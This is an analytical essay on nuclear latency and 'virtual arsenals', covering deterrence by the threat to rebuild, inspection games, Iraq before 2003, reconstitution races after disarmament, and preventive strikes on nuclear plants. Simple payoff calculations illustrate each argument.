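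Quinlan was also writing about a disarmed world, where the reply is weaker. If a treaty allowed every former nuclear power to keep its plants, keeping them would do a government little diplomatic harm and so would be weak evidence of its resolve.

### High stakes and visible restraint

An attacker will believe the threat only if the defender has enough at stake to make building a bomb worthwhile. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build a bomb in response. The threat is more believable when the defender could lose a war. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, a White House staff memorandum predicted that a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapons capability. Argentina lost and did not build a bomb, so the prediction was wrong, but deterrence depends on what people expect beforehand.

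A state shows restraint by joining and complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by avoiding work that has no civil use, such as preparing a test site. Its rivals then have less reason to bomb its plants or to arm themselves. In Fuhrmann's data, states that showed restraint fared better than states that raced for a bomb.

The political scientist Tristan Volpe doubts that reassurance can go this far. He argues that once a state can both produce bomb material and turn it into a weapon, others believe it will inevitably arm. Fuhrmann accepts that reassurance is hard at that stage but thinks treaties and inspections can still provide it. The dispute matters most for threshold states, because the technology that lets them carry out the threat quickly also makes their promise harder to believe.

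Fuhrmann arranges the conditions as a decision tree, in which each answer leads either to a prediction or to a further question.

| Known enrichment or reprocessing? | High stakes? | Visible restraint? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Failure: the delay is too long and rivals have had no warning. Instability is possible |
| Yes | No | – | Failure: carrying out the threat would cost the defender too much |
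| Yes | Yes | Yes | Threats to build, or to build and strike, may work. Doubt is unlikely to. Instability is unlikely |
| Yes | Yes | No | Doubt, or a threat to build and strike, may work. A threat merely to build is unlikely to. Instability is possible |

Restraint therefore changes which threats a state can make. A threat to build a bomb works only if rivals believe the state will hold off when left alone, and open compliance with a treaty gives them that assurance. The same openness undermines a strategy of doubt, because a rival that is sure there is no bomb yet may decide to attack while there is still time. If a state is racing for a bomb, its rivals may fear that it already has one, but they have no reason to think that leaving it alone will make it stop. The threat of a delayed attack can work with or without restraint, because nobody expects even a newly armed state to launch a nuclear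 strike without provocation.

Restraint has little effect on a rival that is arming against someone else. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to strengthen South Korea's wish for a bomb, but it was more worried about the United States.

In August 2026 Fuhrmann named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to meet his conditions. All three can make bomb material, and few if any foreign observers think they are secretly building weapons. American protection would make it hard to tell how much their own capacity added to deterrence, as has been the case with Japan so far.

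### A worked example

Delay adds one term to the inequality for deterrence, *B* < (*p* − *q*)*C*. Here *p* and *q* are the chances that the state arms if attacked and arms anyway, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, discounts the harm *C* because it comes late. The threat to build deters when

*B* < *δ*(*p* − *q*)*C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker would gain 20 from an attack, that an armed opponent would do it harm of 100, and that delay reduces this harm by a fifth, so *δ* is 0.8. If the state's chance of arming is 0.6 after an attack and 0.1 without one, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, which is more than the gain of 20, so the threat deters. Now suppose the attacker suspects that the state is building a bomb regardless, and puts the chance of arming without an attack at 0.5. The right-hand side falls to 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8, which is less than 20, so the attack goes ahead.

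A long delay can have the same effect. If the discount is 0.8 for each year of delay, a threat worth 40 after one year is worth about 20.5 after four, which is barely enough, and 16.4 after five, which is too little.

A threat to build and then strike relies on a small chance of a much greater harm. If a nuclear strike would do the attacker 5,000 units of harm, and nobody expects one in peacetime, a 1 percent chance that an attack will lead to one gives 0.8 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 40, as before.

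### A game about inspections

In deterrence by doubt, the defender also chooses how much to reveal, which a simple inequality can't capture. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models that choice as a game between a big power known to have advanced weapons and a small power that starts without them.

Only the big power knows how much it would gain by attacking. It may be a dove, which would lose by attacking even an unarmed opponent, a hawk, which would gain by attacking even an armed one, or an opportunist, which wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. Whether the small power's leader is "normal" or "crazy" is known only to the small power. A crazy leader in this model is as rational as a normal one, but is more dangerous to leave armed, for instance because he might share his weapons with terrorists.

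The big power may first send a message. The small power then decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and learns the result in private. Next it decides whether to admit inspectors, who publish what they find and never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

An unarmed small power has reason to refuse inspection, since an opportunist would attack on learning that it had no weapons. An armed one might scare the opportunist off by displaying its weapons, but it has reason to refuse too, because the display may make its leader look crazy. A crazy leader values keeping his weapons in peacetime more than a normal one does, so he has more to gain from a display that might prevent an attack.

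In an illustrative example, an opportunist would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed opponent but lose 30 by attacking an armed one, because the opponent's weapons would do 40 of damage. If it leaves an armed opponent alone, it loses 2 if the opponent's leader is normal and 62 if he is crazy. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that he is crazy, its expected loss is 8, so it will leave an armed opponent alone rather than lose 30. But if a display of weapons convinces it that the leader is crazy, it will attack, because losing 30 is better than losing 62. Without inspections, it has to guess whether the weapons exist. Assuming for simplicity that a normal leader is as likely to have them as a crazy one, it will hold back if it thinks the chance that they exist is above about 31 percent.

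Inspections can therefore make the spread of weapons more likely. If they always reveal whether the small power is armed, it knows that an opportunist will attack whenever it is unarmed, so it tries to arm. The big power would like to promise not to attack an opponent that inspectors find unarmed, but it can't make that promise binding. If it forgoes inspections, doubt gives the small power some protection, and a normal leader may not bother to build weapons. This protection depends on some small powers arming, because the big power would have no doubt if none ever did.

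Whether ambiguity benefits the big power depends largely on how expensive weapons are for the small one. If they are very expensive, the small power won't build them even under inspection, so ambiguity has no benefit. If they are cheap, it will very probably build them anyway, and an opportunistic big power would want to know whether it has succeeded. At intermediate costs, Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of big power can be better off with ambiguity, contrary to the usual argument for inspections.

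Ambiguity doesn't stop hawks from attacking the small power, and it leads some opportunists to attack when they would have held back had they known it was armed. Friendly words from the big power may not help either, because hawks and doves both want the small power to stay unarmed, so both have the same reason to sound conciliatory. If hawks are much more common than doves, the small power will disbelieve the message and arm.

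### Iraq before 2003

Iraq seemed to fit this model closely. Duelfer found that between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion, Saddam chose not to have weapons of mass destruction in militarily significant amounts. Yet his government obstructed the United Nations inspectors who might have confirmed this. Baliga and Sjöström use him as an example. They cite an account in which he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared an Iranian invasion.

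Fear of Iran would also explain why Iraq might stay ambiguous despite American hostility. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be growing strong. The country sometimes does best to keep both uncertain about its strength, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is.

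The Iraqi records do not support this explanation. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) reports that scholars have found no strategy of "deterrence by doubt" in millions of captured pages, and that the Iraqi general who coined the phrase later retracted it. Saddam told his senior colleagues in a closed meeting that nothing was left, "not even one screw". Duelfer found that the regime avoided writing things down, so the records may be incomplete. But Iraq also spent a decade telling the world that it had no such weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of creating doubt.

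Historians who have used the archives offer other reasons for the obstruction. Gregory Koblentz points to the Special Security Organization, which had hidden weapons from the inspectors in the early 1990s and protected Saddam from coups. Saddam would have had to open that agency to inspectors to give a full account of the earlier deception. American intelligence had penetrated the inspectors' ranks, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a government that could not get sanctions lifted either by revealing more or by continuing to deny, and whose leaders had trouble making subordinates carry out their policy.

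Iraq is therefore poor evidence that states choose ambiguity as a deterrent, but it is better evidence of how doubt affects an attacker. Whatever its cause, the doubt was real, and it did not prevent the invasion. Contributors to the political science blog Duck of Minerva argue that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Washington suspected it was trying to do. If so, doubt helped cause the war. This can also happen in the game. With the illustrative numbers above, once the big power puts the chance that the leader is crazy above about 47 percent, leaving him armed is worse for it than fighting him, so it attacks whether or not he has weapons. In the model's terms, the Bush administration's claim that Saddam had ties to al-Qaeda was a claim that he was crazy. How far officials believed their own case remains in dispute. If they had decided on war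 for other reasons, they were hawks, and neither doubt nor disclosure would have stopped them.

The model's least realistic assumption for Iraq is that a government can always prove it is unarmed. Saddam's officials lied to the inspectors, and he then destroyed his remaining weapons in secret and without records. When Iraq later admitted to parts of its old programmes, American officials took this as further proof of dishonesty. Iraq let inspectors back in before the invasion, but Helfont describes how, by then, they and the intelligence agencies distrusted everything the Iraqis said.

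## The race to rebuild in a crisis

In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, no government could be sure that its rivals had really disarmed, just as Iraq's enemies could not be sure about Iraq, and every government would know that its rivals could rebuild. Critics of virtual arsenals think a crisis would then set off a reconstitution race. A government that expected war would start building bombs, its rival would start for fear of finishing second, and the winner would be tempted to use its first weapons before the loser had any. The critics therefore argue that virtual arsenals would destroy crisis stability, the condition in which no side in a crisis gains by arming or striking first.

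### Kahn on hidden weapons

Herman Kahn made a large part of this argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), more than twenty years before Schell's book. In passages that Ford quotes, Kahn argued that governments in a disarmed world would have to assume that others had hidden some weapons or components, if only as insurance against everyone else doing the same. He thought such a world would be "hopelessly unstable" unless somebody found a reliable way to deal with these caches.

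Hidden weapons matter more when the remaining arsenals are small. If two countries have 1,000 weapons each and inspectors discover that one of them has hidden ten more, the balance has shifted by 1 percent and nobody needs to rush to build more. If both have promised to keep none, ten weapons could decide a war. Kahn therefore suspected that fairly large arsenals might be safer than very small ones, and wrote that a ban on all weapons depends almost entirely on nobody breaking it.

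He also worried that after a treaty broke down, the side with a lead might feel obliged to perform "a great public service" by attacking its rival before a new balance of terror could form. That lead could come from earlier cheating or faster factories. In 1984 he called such a race to rebuild a mobilization war. The country that mobilized best in a short time might become strong enough to block its opponent's diplomatic and military moves.

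### What the first to finish might do

Schelling took up the problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 1962. He was still unsatisfied in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), where he complained that advocates of abolition never discussed what would happen in a major war. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended, and in a future war nobody would have to invent them.

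Schelling argued that once war looked likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their arsenals, and so would rebuild its own as fast as it could. He also expected responsible governments to have kept back some bomb material, since enough plutonium for a weapon would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

The first country to finish might use its few weapons on the enemy's laboratories and plants, demand surrender, and go on building more. Or it might just threaten to do so unless the enemy let in teams to find and wreck its nuclear facilities. It might also try to kill the enemy's leaders. Schelling noted that a government could regard all of this as self-defence. He concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war."

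Some capacity to rebuild would survive any treaty, so Schelling's argument is an objection to abolition in general, not only to Schell's plan. With a virtual arsenal, however, the government has prepared for the race to rebuild, which shortens the race and gives rivals a reason to prepare too. Even people who favour disarmament have found the argument troubling. A commentator for Foreign Policy In Focus rejects Ford's account of what disarmers believe but agrees with him and Schelling that keeping only the capacity to rebuild could hasten a nuclear war.

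### The comparison with 1914

Kahn, Schelling and Waltz compared the race to rebuild with the mobilization of armies in the summer of 1914. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reproduces long extracts from *Arms and Influence* (1966) in which Schelling explains how that mobilization worked.

The armies of continental Europe consisted largely of reservists, and railways could carry them to the frontier within days. The side that got there first could attack an unprepared enemy. Speed required an elaborate timetable, which officers could not interrupt without throwing the whole movement into confusion. Russia might have mobilized against Austria alone to avoid threatening Germany, but it could not have turned a partial mobilization into a full one if Germany then attacked. Germany's war plan relied on winning major victories before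 the large, slow Russian army was ready, so Germany could not wait while Russia mobilized. Countries took the same steps to prepare for defense as for attack, so their enemies had to treat mobilization as preparation for an attack.

Rebuilding nuclear weapons would resemble mobilizing an army in one important way, because a plant making bombs for deterrence looks the same as one making bombs for a first strike. The comparison is weak in another way, because a finished bomb can be stored for years. An army massed on a frontier is expensive to keep there, and Schelling worried about forces whose readiness soon runs out, such as bombers burning fuel in the air. A government that has built five bombs can stop and wait, which the German general staff believed it could not do. Any pressure to strike immediately would come from the fear that the enemy was about to finish its own bombs.

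Historians also disagree about how far mobilization caused the First World War. An article in Military Strategy Magazine traces the arms race before 1914 to the great powers' use of deterrence and coercion to intimidate one another. If that is right, slower mobilization would not have been enough to keep the peace. This offers little support for virtual arsenals, because a threat to rebuild is also an attempt at deterrence, and governments could use it to intimidate one another in the same way.

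### Waltz on factories and Hamburg

Kenneth Waltz had argued since 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more stable. In his chapter for Mazarr's 1997 volume, he objected that a virtual arsenal gives up the part that deters. Schell proposed deterrence "one step removed", but Waltz wrote that factories cannot stop other factories from making bombs and that only their products can deter.

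Once two countries have weapons that would survive an attack, neither gains by attacking first, because the other can still retaliate. Waltz thought that dismantling those weapons would bring back the temptation to attack, since whichever country rebuilt first would face an opponent that could not yet retaliate. In the meantime, each government would constantly worry that others were learning to rebuild faster.

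He also revived a Cold War scenario, the "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes a city before its opponents can mobilize, and then stops. By the time the victim has rebuilt a bomb, the aggressor holds the city, and the victim must resort to compellence, threatening nuclear war to get it back. A threat to kill millions of people over one city is hard to believe. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford that an aggressor might plan its attack to end before the victim could finish rebuilding.

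Ford observes that ordinary nuclear deterrence has never been very convincing in such cases either, when the aggressor seizes a small piece of land. But a finished arsenal at least makes the aggressor consider the risk on the first day. The difference would matter most to allies. Even when they had many thousands of warheads, American officials worried constantly about whether anyone believed they would use them to defend Europe. Waltz thought a promise to build warheads would "find no credit abroad". Drell and Jeanloz, who wanted former nuclear powers to rebuild on behalf of their allies, considered such a promise plausible.

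### Thirty days against fifty

The danger of a race depends heavily on how quickly each side can finish. Suppose country A needs 30 days to rebuild its first weapons and country B needs 50. If they start together, A has the only nuclear weapons in the world for 20 days. If B notices A's work 15 days late, B finishes on day 65 and A's monopoly lasts 35 days.

B can prevent this by starting more than 20 days before A. The slower country therefore has the stronger reason to start early and in secret, perhaps before there is a crisis. Because A can foresee this, it has reason to respond to faint signs of activity. If A discovers B's work on day 10 and starts at once, it finishes on day 40, ten days before B.

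In twenty days, A may be able to destroy the plants where B is building its weapons, even if that is too little time to win a war. If A can destroy them, its monopoly has no set end. If the plants would survive, A's advantage is temporary, and after day 50 it must expect retaliation for whatever it did in the meantime.

A country might finish its first bomb later than its rival but its fiftieth much sooner. Schelling thought the sensible answer to whether a country "has the bomb" would be a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built most of its own long ago and now maintains them. Acton and two co-authors, whom Ford cites, infer that Russia can probably make far more plutonium cores each year than the United States can.

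Mazarr, who wanted virtual arsenals, called unequal rebuilding times perhaps the most serious challenge to the idea. He also feared that a dictatorship could rebuild faster than a democracy, where legislators and pressure groups might obstruct the work. Ford doubts that a treaty could set a common pace. It would have to cover secret warhead designs, missiles, military procedures and perhaps the conventional weapons that could destroy a rival's plants. A single technical advance might also upset it.

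Ford expects an arms race in the speed of rearming, which he calls a "racing race". Kahn had described how designers might compete in it. The best turret for an American M-60 tank was a single casting, but only a few foundries could make one. Many more factories could produce a slightly worse turret, made in several pieces, in an emergency. Bomb designers could make similar compromises by favouring simple weapons or by making components in advance. Countries that could not afford such preparations might neglect safety. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems who supported virtual arsenals, accepted that crews without recent practice in fitting warheads to missiles would make more mistakes. Practice would help, but a rival might mistake an exercise during a crisis for real rearmament.

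### When it pays to wait

A simple game shows why two governments that both want to stay disarmed might still race. Each must decide whether to hold back or rebuild without knowing what the other has chosen. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Rebuild** | 2 | 1 |

Both sides do best if neither rebuilds. A side that arms alone gets 2, because a temporary monopoly has some use but costs money and ends the treaty. If both arm, each gets 1, and a side that holds back while the other arms gets 0.

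Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and rebuilding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good when

3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 1/2.

Two governments will stay disarmed if each sees a 70 percent chance that the other will hold back. If an alarming report lowers both estimates to 40 percent, both will race to rebuild, although neither has become more aggressive. Each will then see the other's factories start up and conclude that it was right. Schelling describes roughly this situation, in which a government rebuilds because it believes that others are about to.

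If better protection for its plants lets a country that falls behind still finish its weapons, falling behind might be worth 0.8 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which is at least the 1 + *p* from racing whenever *p* is 1/6 or more. A government that sees only a one in five chance that its rival will hold back would still do better to wait. If protection were so good that falling behind was worth more than 1, waiting would be better whatever the rival did.

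Protected plants are one way to reach this safer position. Ford describes another, an "alternatives buffer", in which countries are under less pressure to rebuild because they have other ways to deal with a cheater. If several countries could quickly destroy a new arsenal with conventional weapons, for example, a potential victim could risk waiting. The RAND researchers who proposed virtual abolition thought such action was possible against a state like North Korea but very hard to imagine against Russia or China. The buffer is therefore weakest against Russia and China, where a race to rebuild would be most dangerous.

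If arming alone is worth 4 instead, rebuilding yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which always exceeds the 3*p* from holding back. A government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so no reassurance could help. These payoffs fit a country that is losing a conventional war and could win it with a few bombs, or one that could use a short nuclear monopoly to disarm its rival for good. They also fit Ford's weak state, which wants a bomb against a neighbour's tanks and doesn't mind if everyone else rearms.

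The values of 0 and 4 tend to occur together because both are likely when the winner can destroy the loser's plants. Protecting the plants therefore makes losing the race less terrible and winning it less rewarding. A country that wants the bomb for use against an invading army would still be tempted.

Much of the dispute between Schelling and supporters of virtual arsenals is about which of these games a real crisis would resemble. Acton similarly asks under what conditions states would have little incentive to rearm merely because they feared that an adversary might. A diplomatic quarrel between countries with well-protected plants could plausibly meet those conditions. A major war, which was Schelling's main worry, probably would not, because it raises the value of winning the race and gives both sides a reason to attack the plants.

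### Mazarr's and Blair's answers

Mazarr accepted that countries might race to rebuild but denied that the race would be unstable. He thought it "highly unlikely" that any country would adopt a doctrine of launching its weapons as soon as it had reassembled them.

Ford questions this confidence because leaders can ignore a doctrine, and if the loser's plants are vulnerable, the winner has a strong reason to attack before the loser catches up. Ford also finds the argument odd alongside a common case for taking existing missiles off alert, which is that leaders under pressure would launch on warning of an attack, whatever their official policy. If official policy offers so little protection today, it should not offer much more during a race to rebuild. Ford has the better case here, although Mazarr is right that a country can finish a bomb without using it. Four countries followed the United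 States in building nuclear weapons between 1949 and 1964, and none of them used its first weapons in war.

Blair instead expected countries to rebuild gradually, so that some weapons would be ready while others were still in pieces. The ready weapons, together with inactive ones that an attack could not reach, would act as "ballast" and make the later part of the race calmer. He added that rivals might not notice further preparations. The Soviet Union apparently raised the alert level of its nuclear forces in several Cold War crises without American intelligence finding out.

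Ford considered this an astonishing concession, and he asks why anyone should dismantle ready weapons if they steady a crisis. His objection is a little hasty, because Blair's ballast includes well-protected inactive weapons and he may need only a few ready ones. A world with a few ready weapons on each side could also be safer than one with thousands. But Blair's argument does not address the start of the race. In the example above, neither side has any ballast for the first 30 days, and B has none for 50. The fact that the Soviet alerts went unnoticed is not reassuring either, because a disarmed world would rely on inspectors to detect such activity.

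In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) traces Schelling's position to a belief in the "seemingly limitless power" of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a major crisis. Schelling's own article contains some evidence against that belief. He counts about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and none were used. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, without using them. Yet Schelling asks whether any government would lose a war without using nuclear weapons. The best defence of his argument is that those wars did not threaten the survival of either superpower, and neither North Vietnam nor the Afghan resistance was about to build a bomb. A great power that expected its enemy to have one in three weeks would be under much greater pressure.

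### Whether a slow crisis is a safer one

Supporters of virtual arsenals can argue that a race lasting weeks leaves time for diplomacy. Leaders who receive a warning of missile attack today have minutes to decide how to respond, and a mistake could kill millions of people within the hour. In a disarmed world, a mistaken warning would first cause some factories to start work, and leaders could talk, check the evidence, and stop the factories.

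The two sides do have extra time, but they may not agree on how to use it. Suppose A and B both start on day 0 and their leaders meet on day 20, when A is 10 days from a bomb and B is 30 days away. If they freeze the work, A keeps its lead, so B has reason to refuse. If they keep building while they talk, A will have a bomb first. Negotiators would have to correct this inequality as well as stop the race.

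Schelling suggests that the rivals might agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal for deterrence under the inspectors who had been checking that they had none. In the example, A would have to put off finishing for 20 days while B caught up. A government that expected war would find this hard to accept, but it might still prefer the delay to a fight over the plants. Schelling says only that such a proposal "might, just might" come up. Countries would be more likely to agree if they had settled the terms before the crisis, though a standing plan to rearm would be an awkward part of an abolition treaty.

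Time also gives governments more opportunities to send signals, which Schell saw as an advantage. A country could respond to a serious threat by starting to rebuild, without choosing between doing nothing and going to war. Perkovich and Acton point out that a government might use this option. It might start rebuilding to look resolute, and its adversary, or a great power protecting that adversary, might respond by racing. The race could then begin even though no government wanted a nuclear weapon at the start.

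Schelling himself suggests in *Arms and Influence* that such dangers may have a benefit. A canoe can be safer than a rowboat if its passengers sit more carefully, and leaders who know that any crisis may lead to a nuclear race may try harder to avoid crises. This helps the supporters' case, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to a world with thousands of missiles on alert.

### The comparison with existing arsenals

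Schelling did not claim that nuclear deterrence was inherently safe. He recalled that the United States took a couple of decades to learn how to protect its forces from surprise attack. It replaced exposed bombers and slow, liquid-fuelled missiles with submarines and hardened, scattered silos, so that leaders could wait when unsure whether an attack was under way. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes the historian Benjamin Wilson as saying that perhaps none of Schelling's nuclear ideas mattered more than stability. Schelling was reluctant to give it up for an arrangement whose dangers nobody had studied as carefully.

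By 2009, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 63 years, and he saw no sign of a new arms race among the established nuclear powers. He thought it foolish to exchange this "nuclear quiet" for a world in which every former nuclear power worried about a sudden race to rebuild. Michael Quinlan, who doubted that leaders would think far enough ahead to be deterred by a virtual arsenal, reached a similar conclusion. He preferred a few states with modest arsenals of little political importance to a world with only virtual arsenals.

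The nuclear quiet has become less reliable since Schelling wrote. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes traditional arms control between the United States and Russia as finished now that New START has expired, and reports that some analysts expect Russia, China and the United States to build up their forces in response to one another. That makes existing arsenals a worse alternative than they were in Schelling's time. It does not make virtual arsenals correspondingly better, because the same governments would still be hostile in a disarmed world and would expect less restraint from one another.

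Schelling's picture can also seem unfair, since he imagines a world without the weapons but otherwise unchanged. Governments are unlikely to agree to abolition without first improving their relations, as Perkovich and colleagues want them to, and friendlier governments would be slower to race to rebuild. This is a reasonable defence of abolition, but anyone who makes it gives up Schell's hope that disarmament could work between enemies.

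Ford stops short of rejecting virtual arsenals. He suggests that a deliberate capacity to rebuild may be the "least worst" choice for a former nuclear power, since the means to build bombs are spreading whether or not anyone disarms. This is a stronger argument for keeping some capacity after disarming than for disarming.

### When more than two countries can rebuild

Schelling imagined the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps six to twelve other countries all ready to rebuild nuclear weapons. Ten countries would form 45 pairs of possible rivals, and sixteen would form 120. Schell expected the nuclear balance to be simpler without weapons than it was in the Cold War. Ford finds this unlikely because each government would have to consider how quickly many others could rebuild, separately and in combination.

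The game shows how having more rivals can undermine restraint. A government with one rival will hold back if it is 90 percent confident that the rival will too, since it needs only 50 percent. If it has nine rivals, is 90 percent confident in each, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that all nine will hold back is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. It will then rebuild, even though it trusts each rival as much as before. If its plants were protected, it would still wait, because it would need only about 17 percent. The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because not all the other countries would be enemies and a friend's bomb might even be welcome. But assuming independence leaves out some of the danger, because in practice one country's decision to rebuild would make the next country more likely to do the same.

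Brad Roberts, another contributor to Mazarr's volume, called the spread of such preparations "wildfire" proliferation. It could begin long before a crisis. If the major powers deliberately prepared to rebuild, countries with only the by-products of a civil nuclear industry might start preparing too, and their neighbours would respond. By the time a crisis came, more countries would be able to join the race, and to join it sooner.

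Perkovich and Acton also see a possible benefit in fast rebuilding. If former nuclear powers could rebuild their arsenals quickly, their allies might feel protected and have less reason to seek bombs of their own. The two authors are less confident that this would hold if rebuilding took months. But the ability to rebuild quickly would also frighten rivals, so a treaty that set a rebuilding time would have to balance these effects.

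### Leaders who would rather not know

Fear of setting off a rapid spread of nuclear weapons could also stop a government from responding to a cheater at all. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND researchers, wondered what American president would restart weapons production, except in response to the most extraordinary threat, if doing so would cause countries around the world to arm.

David Kay, who led nuclear inspections in Iraq after the 1991 war, expected leaders with virtual arsenals to go to great lengths to find that nobody had cheated, because admitting a violation would require them to build nuclear weapons again. Governments have ignored violations under much milder pressure. Allied inspectors ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and American officials overlooked Chinese transfers of weapons technology in the 1990s. Admitting these violations would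 have obliged them to act, which threatened relationships they valued.

Kay expects governments to ignore cheating, and Schelling expects them to rearm at the first sign of war. The same government could easily make both mistakes, one after the other. In quiet times, B's leaders explain away reports about A's factories because they don't want to end the treaty. When a crisis comes, they start to race, having already lost 15 days. Their reluctance in peacetime gives A the 35-day monopoly that makes the crisis so dangerous. It also weakens the threat to rebuild, because a cheater that expects others to look away has less to fear.

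### One hedging state among armed ones

A hedging state whose opponent already has the bomb, as Yugoslavia's did, is not in a race to rebuild. Kahn's worry about hidden weapons mostly doesn't apply either, because ten secret bombs might make the hedger much safer but would not let it disarm or dominate an opponent with hundreds.

Waltz's objections apply almost unchanged to hedging states. A threat to build is still one step removed from a threat to use, and the Hamburg grab may be easier against such a state, because the aggressor's own nuclear weapons protect it once the victim has built some. The point about signals also applies. If a hedging state speeds up enrichment to look resolute in a crisis, its opponent may conclude that it is about to make a bomb.

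A fast-spreading race to build nuclear weapons could also happen on a smaller scale if several unarmed rivals in one region were hedging at once. Each would have a reason to build weapons before the others did, although an outside power might restrain them by offering protection or threatening force.

The incentive to strike early remains, but only for the opponent. In the timing example, the opponent is ready on day 0 and has 50 days to attack before the hedging state can have a bomb. The hedging state has no similar chance to strike first with nuclear weapons. Its best hope is that the opponent doesn't notice the work in time or can't destroy enough of it.

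## Attacks on the capacity itself, and the case of Iran

A government that expects a rival to build nuclear weapons may bomb the rival's plants long before they produce one. Such an attack is preventive, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an imminent threat. Daily Maverick (2025) gives Israel's attack on the Arab armies in 1967 as an example of pre-emption and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as one of prevention. Israel called its June 2025 strikes on Iran pre-emptive, saying that Iran could rapidly assemble up to 15 bombs, but by this distinction they were preventive. Latent capacity can invite such attacks because it may frighten a rival well before it can protect its owner.

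### When a strike pays

Let *a* be the chance that a hedging state will build a bomb if nobody attacks it, *s* the chance that it will build one after a strike, and *H* the harm its bomb would do to the attacker. Let *K* be what the strike costs the attacker in losses, retaliation and diplomatic damage. Striking pays when

*K* < (*a* − *s*)*H*.

Suppose the harm is 100 and a strike would cut the chance of a bomb from 0.5 to 0.2. The strike is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 to the attacker, which should go ahead if the cost is below 30. Now suppose the state would probably never have armed, so that *a* is only 0.1, and a strike would raise the chance to 0.2 by persuading its leaders that they need a bomb. The right-hand side is −10, so the strike makes matters worse even if it costs nothing. According to Daily Maverick, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned of this risk before June 2025. He thought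 an Israeli attack could harden Iran's nuclear ambitions and might lead it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The inequality leaves out the value of delay. Suppose a strike leaves the chance of a bomb at 0.5 but postpones it by three years, and the attacker discounts harm by a fifth for each year. The expected harm then falls from 50 to about 26, so the strike is worthwhile if its other harms to the attacker total no more than 24. The attacker may also plan to strike again once the plants are rebuilt.

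A hedging state can make a strike less attractive by showing restraint, which lowers *a*, or by having missiles and allies, which raise *K*. It can also raise *s* by protecting its plants and convincing others that it would use whatever survived to build a bomb. A new enrichment plant raises *a*, but if it is deep enough to survive bombing, it also raises *s* by about as much, so the attacker gains little more from striking than before. A plant in an exposed hall raises only *a*. A plant still under construction inside a mountain may be the most dangerous kind to own, because an attacker can destroy it now but perhaps not in a year's time.

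Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear facilities. They found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had fought the other country before, when its regime was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies differed widely. All three conditions affect how dangerous the other country's bomb would seem, which is *H* in the inequality.

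The two best-known raids had different results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that North Korea had helped to build, and Syria did not replace it. Syria had no other known route to a bomb, while Iraq could switch from plutonium to uranium. Syria also did not retaliate, partly because neither government said much about the raid at the time, which made restraint easier. Iraq still had no bomb nine years after Osirak, so that raid can be used to argue either that preventive attacks delay a weapons programme or that they provoke one.

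### What can survive an attack

Spreading plants over many sites forces an attacker to find and hit them all, and putting them underground limits the damage its bombs can do. Centrifuges, unlike reactors, are small enough to move by lorry before an attack. Keeping a plant secret may protect it better than burying it, but a secret plant doesn't reassure anyone, and a rival that discovers it will probably conclude that the state is building a bomb. Knowledge survives the destruction of buildings, although an attacker can also kill the people who have it.

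Fear of contamination protects working reactors and stores of used fuel more than enrichment plants. Bombing a working reactor or a store of used fuel could spread radioactivity over a wide area, and Israel gave this as a reason for hitting Osirak before it started up. The uranium gas inside an enrichment plant is mainly a chemical danger close to the site.

Even with all this protection, a system for building weapons has more points of failure than a missile submarine at sea. The submarine already has finished warheads, missiles and a crew, and needs only to stay hidden and receive its orders. A state that has yet to build its weapons must preserve six things: its uranium or plutonium, an enrichment or reprocessing plant, a workshop that turns the material into metal, the explosives and electronics, the people to assemble the weapons, and a missile or aircraft. If each had a 90 percent chance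 of surviving an attack, independently of the others, the chance that all six survived would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. An equally well-protected backup for each would raise it to about 94 percent, but only if the attacker didn't find the backups by the same means as the originals, for example through one spy.

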